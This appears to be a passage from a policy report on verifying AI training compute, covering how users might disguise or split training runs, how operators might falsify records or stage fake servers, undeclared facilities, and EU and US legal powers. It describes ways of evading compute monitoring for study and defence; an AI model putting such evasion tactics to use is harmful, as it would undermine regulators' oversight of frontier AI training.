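Scher and Thiergart rate the overall feasibility of compute accounting within a year as medium. This seems optimistic for a large science centre, because re-running jobs could take up to five years to develop and Baker and colleagues still list basic research problems.

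### Users who misdescribe or divide their work

A user might call a training run a simulation, or train a different model from the one in the proposal. A verifier can compare the proposal with the job's telemetry, files and published results, but telemetry is less reliable against unfamiliar disguises. Scher and Thiergart expect that a well-resourced cheater could mislead simple measurements without slowing the job unacceptably. If both the declared and the actual job are AI training, the verifier would have to re-run part of the job or examine the model.

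A user might also split a large run across several accounts or computing providers so that each part looks unremarkable, much as someone might split a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that providers could usually detect this from records that most of them already keep. The proposed method classifies each job as training, potentially training or not training, based on its total compute, its speed and the traffic between its servers. It then adds up a customer's suspect jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.

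When the parts of a divided run train at the same time, the argument holds only if they must exchange a substantial amount of data. In conventional training, they share updates after nearly every step. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts could train almost independently. Researchers have greatly reduced this traffic in experiments, but the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used models of up to 1 billion parameters and only 32 chips. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), it is unclear how far such training can keep up with the frontier, and work on detecting divided runs is preliminary.

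The method depends just as much on identity checks and on providers sharing their records. A single national centre meets these requirements fairly well, because it vets its users and one scheduler records all their jobs. Several centres together meet them only if they agree to exchange records that identify users, since their public job records leave that information out. The records must also go back far enough, because Seferis and Fist assume a developer might spread training over as long as 18 months.

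Seferis and Fist support their case with reasoning rather than tests on real jobs. They prefer false alarms to missed runs, which is reasonable if only a few companies can afford frontier training. At a science centre, a large simulation could exceed the limits for compute, speed and traffic, so the method would label it as training. Staff would have to clear many of the centre's biggest projects by hand.

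A simpler measure would be to track each customer's running total of chip-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to do this and set warnings at certain fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. National centres already track each project's hours, so they could easily add such warnings. A total for each person or institution would be more useful, because one group can have several projects.

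### Operators who alter or omit records

An operator could change an entry, leave out a job or declare fewer chips than it has. To expose any of these, the verifier needs evidence that the operator does not control.

A power meter is the simplest source, and simulations by Kimpson and colleagues suggest that one for the whole facility could be enough to detect a large run. More meters would reduce the error but cost more. Baker and colleagues say that precise accounting might require a sensor for every chip.

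*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record a timestamped hash of all network traffic entering or leaving the data centre. On request, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs correspond to those hashes. If the operator had left out a job, the verifier might find traffic that matched no declared job. The method depends on capturing all the traffic, and other checks would be needed to determine whether the declared jobs are permitted.

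The chips could also keep their own logs, but their security features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Devices separate from the chips are easier to design for security and to replace if someone finds a flaw.

Physical inspection can also fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* discusses a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they staged non-working replica servers for inspectors after the real equipment had gone to China. Inspectors therefore need to test that machines work and look for signs of tampering, as well as reading serial numbers.

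Staff may notice violations that instruments do not detect. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, any of whom might have known about a violation. Altering a log would take far fewer people, but a large undeclared run would probably still involve many. The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, and AI may reduce how many staff a run needs.

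It may also be unclear whether the user, the operator or the government is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators and host governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to detect. If the verifier then found such a violation that neither had reported, this would suggest they were complicit.

### States with undeclared facilities

A state could declare its national centres accurately and train a prohibited model elsewhere, in which case the centres' records would be correct but would not show the run. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the methods for finding such sites and conclude that finding them would be the first part of an agreement to fail as prohibited runs got smaller.

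They draw on Epoch AI's search of public sources, which located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. The search covered only large sites, so a fuller one would find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

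Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. At the utilisation Apertus achieved, a facility of that size could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in about 37 days. Satellites alone are therefore not enough to enforce a limit at that threshold, although they would be more useful for a much higher one.

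*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines another approach, accounting for electricity across a national grid. Adding meters inside declared facilities might also reveal power going to hidden equipment on the same site. The analysis leaves off-grid power for later work.

Shavit, Scher and Thiergart all put more weight on tracking chips from the factory onwards. This is practical for new chips because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of around 10^25 FLOP. Shavit assumes that the chips have secure logging and are in the directory. Chips already sold are harder to cover, since many lack the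 security features and governments may not know where they are.

National intelligence agencies may find facilities that the other methods miss, and they do not need the state's cooperation, but their findings are hard for others to check. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

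## What laws require and whether the practice could extend to AI companies

Every check described so far assumes that the verifier is allowed to see the records. As of December 2026, regulators in the European Union and the United States can demand some facts about AI companies' computing, but none of their main rules focuses on scheduler logs or telemetry. The closest power is the European Commission's general power to request information, which it could probably use to ask a developer for job records in a particular case.

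| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who has to answer | Does it reach scheduler logs or telemetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification of large models | In force | The developer | No, only an estimate of compute and the method |
| EU information requests | Enforceable since August 2026 | The developer | Not by name, but probably if they bear on compliance |
| EU model evaluations | Enforceable since August 2026 | The developer | Perhaps, if the system hosting the model holds them |
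| US reporting order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers and owners of large clusters | No, only totals |
| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026, open for comment | Exporters and holders of chips | The licensing test does not depend on them |
| Outside auditors at six US companies | Voluntary, due by 31 December 2026 | The companies | Depends on each auditor's terms |

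### The EU AI Act

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or the developer expects it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The notification includes the estimated compute and how the developer calculated it. The duty can arise before training starts. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that large runs take considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance. The notification resembles a scientist's proposal to a national centre, but the centre later meters the run itself, while the Commission has only the developer's figures.

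Developers must also keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI of the Act covers the computational resources used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer who does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used. The energy figure then cannot serve as an independent check on compute. The published figure for Apertus has the same weakness.

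These duties can also apply to people who modify someone else's model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission expects them to apply when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier does not know that figure, the threshold for the most powerful class of models is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A project with one of the largest INCITE awards could probably reach that threshold. But Article 2(6) of the Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so much of the AI work at national centres probably falls outside the rules.

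The power to request information is broader. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. A dispute about whether a run had reached 10^25 FLOP would seem to justify asking for GPU-hours, job records or even telemetry. Each request must state its purpose and specify what it covers, so the Commission could not collect all of a company's logs. The request also goes to the developer, so if the developer rented its chips, Article 91 does not oblige the cloud company to supply its own copy of the records. The Commission would then receive its evidence through the company under suspicion. A developer that fails to supply the information properly risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article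 101* page.

The Commission can also evaluate a model directly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Evaluators may request the source code, the model's parameters and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This might help them obtain the logs, but a finished model often runs on different machines from the ones that trained it, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

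Enforcement has only just begun. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nothing in that list suggests that the AI Office has started checking compute. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit that small could investigate one or two disputed runs, but it could hardly check every large developer's job records routinely.

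### US rules and promises

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Biden signed it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Heim and colleagues explain that companies also had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At the Commission's peak rate, that is about 100,000 H100s, more than nine times as many GPUs as Alps has. The order did not require companies to submit logs, and it specified no way to verify the totals they reported.

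The order also covered the customers of cloud companies. To implement that part, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in early 2024 that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained a model above the threshold. Heim and colleagues, writing while the rule was still a draft, wanted to extend identity checks only to those domestic customers with access to enough chips for a frontier model.

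Export controls have since introduced some customer checks. A January rule on licences to export AI chips to China and Macau requires applicants to show that the recipient will screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). They must list any remote users that are based, or have a parent company based, in China, Russia or six other places. If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify that models trained on them will not go to undisclosed users without permission, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. To enforce that last condition, an official would need to know which models were trained on the chips, and a list of customers does not show this.

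The newest rule concerns computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, previously held that renting out computing power was not an export. It took this position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

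Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule on exports of advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

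"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 H100s would reach 12 million. At the utilisation Apertus achieved, they would take about 16 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the US rule can apply to much smaller operations than the EU threshold.

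The licence requirement depends on who owns the customer and how much computing is on offer, regardless of what the customer runs. An official enforcing it would mainly need contracts, ownership records and chip counts. Scheduler logs could help show whether a customer had used more chips than the contract allowed, but telemetry would add little.

Six companies have voluntarily agreed to something closer to an inspection. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor with access to the raw job records could compare them with the training runs a company has declared. But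 the audits at national centres show that an audit can be thorough without testing what any job did, so the usefulness of the companies' audits for verifying training runs will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and required to test.

### Cloud companies as record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies to keep records and check on their customers, much as banks must to prevent money laundering. One cloud company may serve several AI developers, so a regulator would have fewer organisations to deal with. The checks would apply only to customers with enough chips to train or run a frontier model.

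Record keeping, in this proposal, means collecting and retaining data. Verification goes further, because the cloud company actively compares what a customer does with what the customer declared. From interviews with six cloud companies and a review of privacy policies, Heim and colleagues concluded that much of the necessary data already exists:

| Data | Do cloud companies collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
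|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Potentially much of it |
| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | By changing the program, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | By changing the program, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Cloud companies normally cannot inspect these |

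The billing data are the closest equivalent to a national centre's accounts and, like them, set only an upper limit on a customer's compute.

The checking procedure would also be familiar to staff at a national centre. The cloud company would list the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model and collect readings from known programs running on it. When customers asked for that hardware, the company would verify their identity and ask what they would use it for. It would then compare the answer with an automatic classification of the job and follow up doubtful cases. To protect customers' privacy, it could report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

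Automatic classification is the least certain part. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a false alarm could bring in a regulator, and the later tests with disguised training give more reason for caution.

A cloud company may also know less about individual jobs than a national centre does. A customer that rents thousands of whole servers for months could run its own scheduler on them. The bill might then list 10,000 chips for 90 days, but not whether they trained one model or twenty. To find out, the regulator would need the scheduler log, which the customer controls.

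### Developers with close ties to their cloud company

The proposal works best when the cloud company has no stake in the customer's model. If the two are partners, or the same company, Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. Microsoft, for example, has close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon to Anthropic.

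A developer that uses its own machines may not even have a bill, so a regulator would depend on meters that an outsider controls.

OpenAI and Microsoft are an intermediate case. They are separate companies, so an invoice for computing is a cost to one and revenue to the other. A false invoice would have to get past the accountants and auditors of both. This makes it harder to leave chip-hours out of the records, but it does not prevent a false description of what the chips were doing.

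Heim and colleagues suggest remedies including spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and a registry of chip sales and transfers. In the longer term, governments could license cloud companies and require them to be sufficiently independent of their customers. The registry would be particularly useful for developers that own their machines, because it would give the regulator a chip count to compare with the developer's own count.

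### How an AI company differs from a national centre

| | National centre | Cloud company and separate developer | Developer with its own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Operator and user are separate, though both may answer to the same government | Separate companies that profit from each other's success | One management controls the run and its records |
| Project review | Scientists and officials read a proposal | The cloud company checks who the customer is, but has little need to know the purpose | Internal approval |
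| Confidentiality | Much of the work is for publication | Contracts keep the customer's code and data private | Most details of a leading model are trade secrets |
| Scale | Alps: 10,752 GPUs | OpenAI: about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, mostly rented | SpaceXAI: about 615,000 H100 equivalents |

Scale may be the most serious difference between supercomputing centres and AI companies. One per cent of OpenAI's computing is about 17,000 H100 equivalents, more than the entire Alps supercomputer. Over a year, at 32 per cent utilisation, that share could perform about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, enough for 17 training runs at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even a regulator who could account for 99 per cent of OpenAI's chip-hours could not rule out a large undeclared run.

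Project review would be hard to reproduce at AI companies, because they do not compete for public computing time and so have little reason to explain their plans to outsiders. The EU notification comes closest, but it covers only models that the developer expects to reach the threshold, and no panel judges whether the planned computing makes sense.

AI companies could adopt the centres' record-keeping more easily. A large developer presumably already tracks how it divides its chips among its teams, since chips are expensive and in demand. A law could require the company to register each large project before it starts, keep the raw chip-hours and job records for several years, and deposit copies or hashes with an outside body as it creates them. The company could still enter false information, but it would have to do so when it created the records, before it knew what an inspector would ask.

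### Scientists' privacy and companies' secrets

Each job record at a national centre names a person, and over several years the records show when that person worked, on which projects and how often their programs failed. Heim and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law protects individuals but places fewer limits on information about companies. Privacy law could therefore be more of an obstacle at a university's supercomputer than at an AI company.

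A verifier can avoid most of this problem by starting with anonymised totals for each project, which Argonne's public files already make possible. The verifier would need to look more closely only at projects large enough to contain a significant training run, and could ask for names then. It would never need to identify the thousands of scientists who run small jobs.

Trade secrets are a greater problem at companies. Even readings that contain no code can reveal them. For example, researchers have reconstructed the design of neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of GPUs. A list of large jobs would also interest competitors, because it might show when a company was about to finish a new model.

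The EU's procedure for evaluations shows how a regulator can handle such material. Outside experts must keep what they see confidential. Before appointing them, the European Commission considers any shared ownership with developers and any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. If a case could lead to a fine, the developer under investigation receives documents with other companies' secrets removed. The Commission says that only named outside lawyers and experts may see the full versions, and that in exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them.

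Such safeguards work only if companies trust the regulator, and rival states may not trust each other's regulators. Heim and colleagues expect governments to be tempted to misuse any access they gain through oversight. They cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires citizens and companies to help the intelligence services, and US orders in 2022 for access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts. Their preferred technical solution is confidential computing, in which the hardware lets a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest. Nobody had fully validated this for AI oversight when they wrote, and it relies on the kind of protected modes that researchers have repeatedly broken into.

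### Starting with public centres

Public centres could supply evidence that detection research lacks. The controlled tests were tiny compared with a run like the one for Apertus. If a centre published the telemetry and job records from such a run, labelled with what each job was doing, researchers could test whether their methods still work at that scale. AI companies have larger runs but little reason to publish labelled data, and most academic researchers can label their own runs but do not have thousands of GPUs.

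A 2026 proposal would turn this idea into a permanent open observatory, perhaps beginning with Alps. Public machines would contribute labelled readings to a shared archive, at first from the counters already built into their GPUs. Later, they could add separate power sensors, network-traffic monitoring and cryptographic checks. Switzerland's neutrality might make it easier for the United States and China to take part.

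The observatory is modelled on a project in satellite navigation. When Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, outsiders had no independent way to see what the satellites were doing. Within about two months, volunteers had built a network of receivers that publicly monitored the satellites. They could do this because Galileo broadcasts its signal to everyone and the EU had published the format. A supercomputer broadcasts nothing comparable, so each operator would have to agree to take part and could stop at any time.

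Another advantage of national centres as test sites is that they run simulations and AI training on the same chips. An archive of both would let researchers measure false alarms on realistic work. Inspectors could also rehearse there by asking for the raw GPU-hours behind a published model, finding all the jobs in the run, comparing the total with the model estimate and recording how long the exercise took.

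The obvious objection is that nobody doubts the volunteers. Even perfect records from Apertus would not show what a secretive company or a rival state was training. Honest runs also cannot show how well a method detects disguised ones, so the observatory would need to test it on runs disguised on purpose. Some recordings would have to stay private, because public data could help a cheat prepare, much as access to the classifier did in Rahman and Tajdari's tests.

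Governments might also mistake a voluntary scheme for verification. An AI company could contribute telemetry from one modest model, then cite its membership when asked about the rest of its computing. Governments might conclude that the problem was being dealt with and see less need for binding rules.

These are good reasons not to treat membership as proof of compliance, but they do not make the data less useful for research. The observatory could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by publishing what share of each member's computing it monitors, and what share of the world's computing it monitors in total. If Alps were the only member, the second figure would be about 0.05 per cent, based on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips.
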